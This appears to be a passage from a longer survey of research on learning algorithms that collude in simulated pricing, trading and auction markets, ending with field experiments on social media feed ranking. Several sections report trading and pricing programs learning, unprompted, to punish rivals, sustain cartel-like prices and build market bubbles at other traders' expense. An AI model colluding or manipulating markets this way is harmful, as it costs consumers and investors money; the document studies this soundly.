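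In the best-known of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. For that market, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that competing sellers would each charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 per period, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each product.

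Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. If they continue, each earns 0.323 per period, and with $\delta=0.95$ an endless stream of that profit is worth $0.323/0.05=6.46$. Suppose seller A's table contains 6.46 for keeping its price and 6.48 for cutting it to 1.58. A makes the cut, takes customers from seller B and earns 0.355. In the new state, however, B has usually responded with a cut of its own, so A's best entry there is only 6.20. With $\alpha=0.15$, the entry for cutting becomes

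$$0.85\times 6.48+0.15\times(0.355+0.95\times 6.20)\approx 6.44.$$

Leaving its price unchanged now has the higher estimate, so A will normally do that the next time both prices are 1.78. The program has no model of B and no concept of punishment. Retaliation affects it only by lowering the numbers in some rows of the table.

A program that always chose the highest entry would never learn about the other prices, so it must also explore, usually by charging a random price some of the time. A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will, under mild conditions, eventually find the best policy. That guarantee no longer holds when another program is learning in the same environment, so researchers have to run the simulation to see what happens.

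### Two sellers with fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues let each program choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 table entries. The programs began by pricing at random and explored less over time. The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, and counted a run as finished when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the range, runs took 850,000 periods on average.

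They measured the result as a profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^{N}$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ is the monopoly profit. Competitive pricing gives zero and perfect collusion gives 100%. The gain was between 70% and 90% across all the learning and exploration settings they tried, and 85% in the combination they examined most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one of two sellers had a quarter of the other's costs, the gain was still 71%. A competitor that entered and left the market at random did more damage, bringing the gain below 60%.

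High prices alone do not show that the programs learned a strategy, since the programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by making punishment impossible or pointless, and the programs then priced roughly competitively. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, profits were close to the competitive level. When they reduced $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for most of that.

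The researchers then took pairs that had finished learning and forced one seller to undercut for a single period. In runs that had settled at 1.78, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the original cut. The seller that had undercut, now free to choose again, priced slightly above its rival. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. With the prices from the worked example, the seller gains about 0.03 in the period when it undercuts and loses about 0.07 in the first period of punishment. Over the whole episode, undercutting lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

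It is less clear whether the response counts as punishment. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that competitive firms also answer a price cut with a price cut, because doing so earns them the most in the short term. Only a response that sacrifices short-term profit is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. By this standard the evidence is mixed. Against a rival charging 1.55, the most profitable price for that period is about 1.51, so a seller charging 1.54 has not cut its price below the most profitable level. But a small forced cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, also sends both sellers down to about 1.55 before they recover together. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices would not overshoot like this if the system were only returning to its stable state.

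In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) review other doubts about these strategies. Epivent and Lambin found that programs punish price rises as well as price cuts, even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. A seller has no reason to punish a rival for charging more, so some apparent punishment may be a reaction to any unfamiliar state.

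Abada and Lambin object more broadly that seemingly collusive prices result from too little exploration. They studied programs that buy, store and sell energy, and found high prices there too. They argue that the programs stop experimenting before they learn how profitable competition would be. Calvano and colleagues' results support this only in part. Programs that explored little often did not respond to their rival in the most profitable way, as one would expect if Abada and Lambin were right. But the gain tended to be highest when programs explored extensively and learned slowly and persistently, although taking either too far eventually reduced it. In the case with an 85% gain, both programs were responding to each other in the most profitable way in about half the runs, and on average a program could have added only 0.2% to its discounted profit by changing its strategy. Poor exploration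 therefore explains some high prices in these simulations, but not those in the runs where neither program could do better.

### How long learning takes

If the programs changed prices every hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Changing them every minute would cut this to about 19 months, but a period has to be long enough for customers to react and for the seller to measure the effect on profit. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of $\delta=0.95$, profit 100 periods ahead counts about 0.6% as much as current profit, so the firm would put almost no value on profits that arrive after hundreds of thousands of periods of experiments.

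Den Boer and colleagues also report that the first alternative pricing rule outperforms Q-learning. This is consistent with the tiny loss Calvano and colleagues measured, because they measured what a program could gain by changing its strategy after its rival had finished learning. A firm choosing software also has to count the profit it would lose while the software learns.

Calvano and colleagues give several reasons why the delay might be shorter in practice. Profits start to rise well before learning is complete, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test the value of such training, they paired programs that had each learned with a different partner. The gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned about coordinating was specific to its old partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth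 of the original learning time. If prices changed hourly, that could still take years. Conjeaud and colleagues, however, cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which programs trained outside the market where they would operate did not sustain collusive prices.

A faster learning method removes much of the delay. Q-learning is slow because it corrects one entry at a time and learns nothing about a price of 1.55 from a trial at 1.54. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, a newer method that uses neural networks to estimate the value of every possible price at once and explores more in situations where its estimates are less certain. In the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues', these programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years at hourly prices. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments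 that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, the gain from undercutting was typically only hundredths of a percent, so a program would have gained little by finding it.

More sophisticated learning can produce less collusion. Deng and colleagues found that Q-learning colluded more than several methods based on neural networks. One of these newer methods, proximal policy optimization, was less prone to collusion than the others. The researchers attribute the differences partly to how each method explores. A firm that upgrades its pricing program could therefore make collusion more or less likely, depending on the replacement.

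The objection about time is strongest for shops and fuel stations and weaker where a period lasts a fraction of a second. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions can take place in financial markets within days or even hours. But they add that their model would have to represent supply and demand differently to apply there, and that individual traders usually have less power over prices than shops do.

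### Sellers who change prices at different times

In the simulations described so far, both sellers set their prices at the same time. In Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, journal version 2021), they take turns. The products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets every customer, and each program sees only its rival's current price when it chooses its own. With seven possible prices and 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, in which both sellers earned more than in competition and neither could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of these runs, the sellers reached the monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit. When Klein forced one seller to undercut in those 241 runs, prices fell for a few periods and then jumped back to the monopoly price. Undercutting left that seller with less profit.

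With 25 possible prices, the sellers instead undercut each other in small steps until the price was low, then one raised it sharply and the process began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. In each run, the same seller always raised the price first, at its own expense, while the other kept undercutting it and took most of the profit. High average prices can therefore persist even when one program is optimizing badly. Klein adds that the programs did no better in this game than people had done in a laboratory version of it.

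Real sellers rarely change prices in unison or in strict alternation. One pricing software company advises customers to make their most aggressive moves outside their competitors' business hours. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore had two Q-learning programs each update prices at random times, and varied the probability that both would update together. Less synchronized updates generally weakened collusion, but the size of the effect depended on what price information the programs received. Programs that received the rival's current price continued to collude under almost any timing. Programs that received only the rival's average price since their own last update, or no prices at all, colluded only when updates were highly synchronized.

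This result supports a limited form of the messiness argument. Irregular timing can prevent an unintended strategy, but it is much less effective when each seller can check the other's price before acting. Klein's sellers had that information, which may be why they colluded even though they never moved at the same time.

### High prices without threats

Some programs reach outcomes that look like collusion even though they have no memory and cannot punish anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had Q-learning programs bid against each other in repeated auctions, with online advertising in mind. The programs learned to bid well below the item's value in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Such low bids are the buyers' equivalent of sellers charging high prices. The programs learned to bid competitively in second-price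 auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid and bidding the item's full value is the best choice whatever the others do.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to the incentive in a first-price auction to outbid a rival by only one step. After a random bid disturbs the pattern, these small steps help the programs return to low bids together. Bidding became more competitive when the auctioneer also told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, because the programs could then work out what other bids would have earned. Withholding this information made the unintended low bids more likely, contrary to what the messiness argument would suggest.

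*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) explains how this can happen with even less information. Two bandit algorithms, which record the average payoff of each action and have no representation of states, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each seller chooses a high or a low price. Neither algorithm has any information that it has a rival.

Suppose each seller earns 0.6 when both prices are high and 0.3 when both are low. If the prices differ, the cheap seller earns 1 and the expensive one earns nothing. Whatever the rival does, the low price pays more. But the program has only averages to go on. If the rival happens to choose the same price in a fraction $m$ of periods, whichever price the program picks, then the high price earns $0.6m$ on average and the low price earns $0.3m+(1-m)$. The high price looks better whenever

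$$m>\frac{1}{1+0.6-0.3}\approx 0.77.$$

So if the sellers' choices match more than about 77% of the time, both programs will estimate that the high price is more profitable. This happens because each program wrongly attributes the effect of these matching choices to its own price, not because it has learned that a price cut would bring retaliation.

Whether the choices match depends on how much randomness the learning rule contains. Douglas and colleagues prove that two copies of the same deterministic bandit algorithm always end up charging the high price, because they start with the same information and so make the same choices throughout. Algorithms that explore at random only early on sometimes settle on the high price, depending on which prices they happened to try together. Algorithms that keep exploring at a fixed rate never settle on it in the long run, because their random choices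 repeatedly make their prices differ, which reveals the profit from undercutting.

These results make it harder to infer a strategy from a high price. A rule that stopped software from using competitors' prices would not prevent this kind of outcome. Requiring programs to keep exploring might, but firms would have a reason to resist, because permanent random pricing costs money. Douglas and colleagues note that algorithms that stop exploring are the better choice for a firm in the long run. However, a prisoner's dilemma with two prices is a very simple market, and two real firms are unlikely to run identical deterministic programs from identical starting data unless they bought them from the same supplier.

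### Who chooses the settings

The simulations usually give both sellers the same learning method and settings, and start them at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues argue that such close synchronization suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, tested what would happen if each seller chose its settings to maximize its own profit.

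Carissimo and colleagues treated the choice of settings as a game of its own. Each of two firms picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning program, with ten possible values for each. That gives each firm 1,000 options, for a million pairings. The researchers ran each pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and scored each firm on its average profit over the whole run, including the profit lost while learning. They found only one equilibrium, a pair of settings where neither firm could earn more by changing its own. Both firms chose the same settings at that equilibrium, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. In every pairing that produced highly collusive prices, the two firms had different settings and at least one could have earned more by changing its own. They conclude that strong collusion requires someone to choose both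 firms' settings together, which they call orchestration.

The study shows that high prices are much less likely when firms tune their software competitively, but its design favours that conclusion. The programs have less opportunity to settle into a stable pattern because the exploration rate never declines and the runs are less than a twentieth as long as Calvano and colleagues' programs needed on average. Firms also may not search through a thousand settings. Many would accept the supplier's defaults, and a supplier with several customers in one market could choose settings that suit all of them. Carissimo and colleagues raise a similar concern that online platforms that provide pricing software to their own sellers could coordinate high prices without the sellers communicating.

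### Markets that include human sellers

Most simulations assume that every seller uses a learning program, but in many markets some people still set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies this case mathematically. In its model, $N$ sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Prices range from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The programs begin in an equilibrium, possibly with very high prices. Then one seller replaces its program with a person, who is assumed to follow a no-regret strategy, meaning that the average profit lost by not using the best fixed price shrinks towards zero.

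If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price can be at most

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

This limit is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. With two sellers it is 0.85, so the result offers little protection in the small markets that most simulations study. Adding more human sellers lowers the price further, and with five of them it cannot exceed about 0.09, whichever sellers they replace. These limits assume that the remaining programs keep their previous strategies. If the programs can detect which sellers are human and adjust, a single person no longer guarantees a lower price, even in a large market.

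Laboratory experiments reviewed by Collina and colleagues had mixed results. In two, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In another, prices were lower in markets that combined people and algorithms than in markets with people alone, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating with each other. This agrees with the evidence from rematched programs that collusion depends heavily on who the other sellers are.

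These simulations show that software can learn to keep prices high and temporarily punish rivals that undercut it, without being instructed to or planning far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all present and future periods add up to only 20 periods' worth of profit, yet the high prices can last indefinitely. The simulations cannot show that software in use today has learned such a strategy. Klein considers it unlikely that any firm's pricing software runs entirely on Q-learning, and firms seldom disclose what they use instead. Klein, like Calvano and colleagues, suggests that competition authorities could obtain a firm's actual program and test it in a simulation of its market, including by forcing a rival to undercut it.

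## Simulated markets with added noise and hidden information

Q-learning programs can learn to collude even when they cannot observe what their rivals do. Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), a follow-up that tested the programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's cartel model. The programs learned to start a price war after a low price, whether a rival had cheated or demand had fallen. These price wars were harsh at first and then faded.

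A sharper test of the messiness argument is to increase the noise until such a strategy fails, then see what the programs do instead. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) ran this test in a simulated financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

### A market with hidden orders

Dou and colleagues start from Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading on private information. In each period, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what the asset will pay at the end of the period. This value, $v$, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and their combined order $u$ is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, observes only the total of these orders.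 Dou and colleagues add a large group of investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more of it the further its price falls below its average value. Neither speculator can observe $u$ or the other's order.

With the study's baseline settings, the price works out at roughly

$$p = 1 + 0.002\,(x_1+x_2+u),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the speculators' orders, and each speculator earns $(v-p)\,x_i$. Suppose the asset will pay 2. If the speculators compete, each buys about 167 units, which drives the price up to 1.67, and each earns about 56. If they act as a cartel, each buys only 125, the price stops at 1.50, and each earns 62.5. Colluding in this market therefore means trading less on what you know. Perfect collusion pays 12.5% more than competition, so a profit gain of 100%, on the scale that Calvano and colleagues used, is a fairly modest sum of money.

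A speculator's typical order in this market is around 100 units, so noise with $\sigma_u=0.1$ is about a thousandth of that size and noise with $\sigma_u=100$ is about as large as the order.

Before running any programs, Dou and colleagues worked out what fully rational speculators could achieve. Price-trigger strategies support collusion only if the last price is a good guide to what the other speculator ordered, and heavy noise trading makes it a poor one. The price is also a poor guide when too few investors ignore news. The market maker then concentrates on guessing $v$ from the order flow, so speculators have to keep their orders small enough to hide among the noise. The researchers prove that no price-trigger equilibrium exists in either case.

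They then replaced the rational speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program's table had a row for every combination of the last price, the last asset value and the current asset value, and a column for each of 15 order sizes. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor was 0.95. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and every run continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

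### Price triggers when noise is low

At $\sigma_u=0.1$, the programs reached a profit gain of about 75%, or roughly 10% more money than competing speculators would make. To find out how they did this, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for one period. It earned more at the other's expense, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

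The programs reacted similarly when the disturbance came from the noise traders. A shock equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on average. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, which were much weaker one period later. This roughly matches a price-trigger strategy, with no reaction below a threshold and a standard punishment above it. Without the last price in their memory, the programs' profit gain fell to zero.

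The programs' behavior only partly resembles that of Green and Porter's cartel. The programs recorded the price to the nearest of 31 levels, so the smallest shock may not have registered. With $\sigma_u=0.1$, a shock of 2.5% of an average order is about 25 standard deviations of the noise. Ordinary bad luck would therefore almost never trigger a reaction from these programs, whereas it regularly starts price wars among Green and Porter's firms.

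As the noise increased, the profit gain fell and fewer runs ended in price-trigger strategies. Those strategies remained the main route to collusion up to a $\sigma_u$ of about 2.7, which is less than 3% of a typical order. This evidence suggests that the messiness argument is right about one kind of unintended strategy, because fairly small amounts of noise were enough to stop the programs from learning to police each other.

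### High profits from bad learning

Price-trigger strategies had largely disappeared by the time the noise level $\sigma_u$ reached about 20. At $\sigma_u=100$, when the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react, and the first returned to its usual order in the next period. Profits still exceeded the competitive level, and the profit gain began to rise again as the noise grew, reaching about 70% at $\sigma_u=100$.

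The cause is a flaw in how the programs learn from bad luck. Noise trading changes the profit on a large order more than on a small one, so aggressive trades have more erratic results. After a run of bad luck, a program's estimate for an aggressive trade can drop below its estimate for a cautious one. The program then stops making the aggressive trade, so it collects almost no new data on it and never corrects the mistake. After a run of good luck, it keeps making the trade, and later results bring the estimate back down to its true value, so only the errors that discourage aggressive trading last. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and describe the result as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

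A worked example shows how hard the learning problem is. Suppose again that the asset will pay 2 and that each speculator orders 150 units. If one of them raised its order to 175, its average profit would rise from 60 to 61.25. But with $\sigma_u=100$, the profit on the larger order varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 35. A Q-learning estimate is a weighted average that favours recent results. If the trials are independent, and effects on later periods are ignored, the standard deviation of the estimate settles at

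$$35\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha=0.01$ this is about 2.5, twice the improvement that the program needs to detect. With $\alpha=0.001$ it is about 0.8, and the improvement starts to stand out.

Running the simulation for longer would not help, because a program with a fixed learning rate discards old results as fast as it gathers new ones. With $\alpha=0.01$, its estimates are about as reliable as an average of 200 trials, even after a billion trials. More data normally offset the effects of noise, but only if the optimizer retains what it learns from them.

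The level of noise also affected who lost money to the speculators. The table gives the average profit per period in the baseline market, where the market maker roughly broke even throughout.

| Noise ($\sigma_u$) | Each speculator | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

By the model's formulas, each speculator would earn about 49 under competition and about 55 in a perfect cartel. The programs therefore earned close to the cartel's profit at all three noise levels, although they learned something like a cartel's strategy only at the lowest. Dou and colleagues find that both kinds of collusion damage the market in the same ways. Prices reflect less of what the speculators know, stray further from the asset's true value, and move more in response to other people's orders.

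Noise made each program a worse optimizer, since it missed trades that would have raised its own profit. But because both programs missed such trades, together they earned more, at the other traders' expense. A messy environment therefore doesn't necessarily keep optimizers harmless. The programs needed no clever strategy to get this result. They didn't need foresight either, since raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 made little difference to the profit gain when noise was high, though it increased the gain when noise was low.

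Adding speculators did not reliably lower the profit gain. With high noise, the gain rose as the number of speculators increased from two to nine, although under the paper's theory of over-cautious traders it should fall. With low noise, the gain fell once there were more than about four speculators, as one would expect of a cartel.

### When one firm buys a better learner

At high noise, the programs' excess profits depend on their learning rate, $\alpha$. At $\sigma_u=100$, two programs with $\alpha=0.1$ had a profit gain of about 80% each, while two with $\alpha=0.001$ had only about 20%. The slower learners averaged over more trials and learned that aggressive trades are profitable, and the resulting competition removed most of the extra profit.

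If only one program had the lower rate, that better learner gained about 120%, more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, and its rival gained about 10%. A firm therefore earns more with the better learner whichever program its rival uses, gaining 120% instead of 80% if the rival has the higher rate and 20% instead of 10% if the rival has the lower one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does best by upgrading its software, but both earn less when both upgrade than when neither does.

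Dou and colleagues think the firms might avoid this outcome. When they let each program also learn which learning rate to use, the programs settled on high rates, which kept their joint profits up. Carissimo and colleagues found the opposite with pricing software, where letting each firm choose its own settings nearly eliminated collusion. The trading result holds only if every firm indefinitely forgoes a profitable upgrade, which seems fragile in a market that a newcomer with a better program can enter.

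For price-trigger collusion at low noise, by contrast, the gain was highest when both programs used a learning rate of 0.01, and it dropped to about 40% at 0.001 and 30% at 0.1. The baseline experiments gave both programs identical settings, which helps both kinds of collusion, but the programs still made substantial excess profits when their learning rates differed. All of them used Q-learning, so the experiments do not show what would happen between firms that use different learning methods from each other.

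Training time is a more serious obstacle. Runs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Each period lasts the life of one asset, so even if a new option expired every minute, the fastest runs would take 38 years. In a conference response with the same title as the paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) asks whether any firm would train a program for so long, whether it would have enough data, and whether market conditions would stay the same in the meantime.

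Yang finds the programs' caution more convincing because it also appears in other simulated markets. In work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, market makers that use Q-learning do not undercut each other's prices, which hurts their customers. In Yang's own model of a currency crisis, the same bias can protect the public, because Q-learning speculators attack the currency less often than they might and so avoid setting off a crisis.

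### Sellers who face noisy demand

Most theoretical work on pricing algorithms leaves out noise. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) criticize many studies for this omission, including *The Illusion of Collusion*, in which sellers that ignored each other drifted into high prices. Wu and Zeevi add noise and ask whether sellers still reach high prices.

In the model, each seller repeatedly fits a straight line to its past prices and sales, works out which price would bring in the most revenue next period, and charges that price plus a small random amount so that it keeps learning. An "informed" seller includes its rivals' prices in the calculation, while an "oblivious" seller uses only its own.

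Suppose there are two sellers and, as in one of Wu and Zeevi's simulations, each one's sales are

$$d = 2.5 - p_{\text{own}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{rival}} + \text{noise}.$$

Competing sellers would both charge about 1.56, and a cartel would charge about 2.08. An oblivious seller's price may happen to rise and fall in step with its rival's. When both prices rise by 1, the seller loses 1 unit of sales from its own increase and gains 0.4 from the rival's. It concludes that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by only 0.6 units, which makes the best price appear to be $2.5/(2\times0.6)\approx2.08$, exactly the cartel's price. If the two prices instead vary independently, the seller measures the true loss of 1, and repeated adjustment brings both sellers to 1.56.

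The outcome therefore depends on how much independent variation the data contain. Wu and Zeevi first let the random price changes shrink over time at the rate that would suit a monopolist. Of three runs with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the cartel price and one near neither. The noise did not prevent unintended high prices, but whether they arose depended on chance.

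Wu and Zeevi then show why sellers would be unlikely to stay in this situation. If one oblivious seller varies its price much more than the others, it learns well while they learn badly, which gives them a reason to experiment more too. When they all keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments cost every seller some revenue. A seller can avoid that cost by taking its rivals' prices into account. In the model, such an informed seller always earns more in the long run than an oblivious one, and prices become competitive as soon as informed sellers are present.

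This result agrees with the high-noise trading experiments. When excess profits come from poor learning, a firm can gain by learning better, which shrinks those profits. The result doesn't show that excess profits would also shrink when the threat of a price war sustains them. Unlike Calvano and colleagues' programs, Wu and Zeevi's sellers aim only at the next period's revenue, so even the informed ones can't learn that undercutting today will provoke a response tomorrow.

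### Programs that build bubbles together

In all these simulations, the programs respond to recent events without planning future moves. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies trading programs with an explicit planning module, which they use to predict how a trade now will change the conditions they trade in later.

The simulated market contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. It also has arbitrageurs, who bet against prices that look wrong but can only trade a limited amount. A few well-informed speculators can exploit this by all buying at once. The price jumps and the feedback investors follow, which pushes it up further. The speculators can then sell to them near the top. They can also do the reverse, driving the price too low and then buying back cheaply.

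Dou identifies two reasons why this is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan, since whoever sells first gets the best price. If someone spoils the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish them. The programs still learned to coordinate without communicating, using a compounded form of price-trigger rule. When feedback trading was strong, they converged on creating bubbles and profiting from them, which made the market much less stable.

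This is the best simulation evidence here against the claim that messiness removes the advantage of planning. The programs manipulated the market without being instructed to, which required giving up immediate profit for a later gain that depended on how several other parties would react. Barak and Edelman expect plans of this sort to fail.

The conditions suited planning, though. The researchers supplied the planning module, and the programs had a stable market to practise in. The feedback investors they exploited reliably chased rising prices, which made the near future easier to forecast. The plan covers one bubble and its collapse, a long horizon for a trading program but a short one for a chief executive. The experiment shows that a planner can do well in a noisy market when it can find some regularity to exploit. It does not test a market where the feedback investors change their behaviour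 after losing money a few times.

### Where human traders keep an advantage

Excess profits among programs are weak evidence of how the programs would do against people with better information. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model instead of simulations. Human investors each receive a private signal about an asset's value. AI traders receive no signal and use Q-learning to learn from market prices. Each trader is too small to move the price alone, so none has the power to collude. The AI traders' learning rate also falls towards zero, so they eventually average out the noise and avoid over-pruning.

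The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders in this model, because they use the price as well as their own signals. The more interesting comparison is with naive humans, who trade on their own signals and ignore what the price could tell them. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of the asset's value, $\sigma_M$ that of the error in a private signal, and $\sigma_z$ that of noise trading. Suppose for simplicity that all the humans, whose share of the market is $\psi$, trade in the naive way. For each unit by which the signal rises, a human buys

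$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\gamma\,(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_M^2)}$$

more units, where $\gamma$ measures the cost of trading. Across many people the errors in the signals cancel, so an AI trader can infer the asset's value from the price with an error of $\sigma_z/(\psi\beta)$. The price is a better guide than a private signal only if this error is smaller than $\sigma_M$, or

$$\sigma_z<\frac{\psi\,\sigma_M\,\sigma_v^2}{\gamma\,(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_M^2)}.$$

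The right-hand side is close to zero when private signals are very accurate, since the price then adds little to what people already know. It is also close to zero when the signals are very poor, because people trade on them so little that the price contains almost no information. It is largest when $\sigma_M=\sigma_v$, where it equals $\psi\sigma_v/2\gamma$.

According to one of the paper's theorems, if noise trading exceeds that maximum, even naive humans earn more than the AI traders, however good or bad their signals are. With the paper's illustrative values, in which humans make up 60% of the investors and half of them are naive, the maximum is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the asset's value. When noise trading is below 0.15 times that standard deviation, the AI traders beat the naive humans, but only if private signals are of middling quality.

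These results support the claim that messiness lowers performance, and they show that hidden information is the main reason. However much an AI trader practices, it cannot learn information from the price that the price does not contain. But the model assumes that only the humans have the private information. A trading firm that bought the same data for its software would remove that advantage, so the results are better evidence about the value of information than about the limits of AI.

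*The Limits of AI Trading* also predicts that AI traders that start with different settings will converge on the same strategy, and that the profit per trader will fall towards zero as more of them use it. Data on real funds match this only partly. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) finds that hedge funds using AI did better than other hedge funds in the early years, but that their lead then declined, even for the early adopters. However, the returns of AI funds move together less than those of other funds, the opposite of what one would expect if they had converged on one strategy. The AI funds' lead may have shrunk because rivals improved or because particular opportunities ran out.

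## Experiments on live social media and video feeds

Social media feeds are easier to study than real markets, where nobody can reduce the noise to see how traders respond. Researchers can give randomly chosen users a different ranking and compare them with everyone else. They have done this on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter), mostly around American elections. The experiments show how well recommenders raise the metrics they optimize and what else changes when they do.

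### How a platform ranks a feed

Recommenders usually rank posts by a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions, as noted earlier. With $w_k$ as the weight on action $k$, the sum is

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{action }k).$$

Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The predictions included the chances that a user would retweet a post, reply to it, watch its video or linger on it for at least two minutes. The weights Twitter published that month were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report to moderators.

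Suppose a holiday photo has an 8% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, giving it a score of 0.067. A provocative political post has a 2% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, giving it a score of about 0.096. The post ranks above the photo even though the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. If the chance of a report were 0.1%, the post would score −0.089 and rank below the photo. The order of a feed therefore depends heavily on weights that people choose, and platforms revise them, as Facebook did in 2018 when it began to favour comments and reshares.

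Engineers compare weights and models in A/B tests and tend to keep the versions that bring users back. Many platforms also ask some users whether a post interested them, train a model to predict the answers and add that prediction to the score. At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that this can improve retention. Survey answers are scarce, though, so clicks and viewing time still dominate.

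### Gains over a simple rule

A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, is about the simplest rule a platform could use. Engagement ranking keeps people on the platform longer. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent substantially less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

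In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

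So a recommender working from noisy data on tastes it cannot observe does somewhat better than a simple rule. But a chronological feed is easy to beat, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison. Its browser extension intercepted posts before Facebook, Reddit and X displayed them and replaced the platforms' ranking with another. The 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two of the alternatives moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties' supporters and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes of each party. The last inserted articles from 95 credible news sources.

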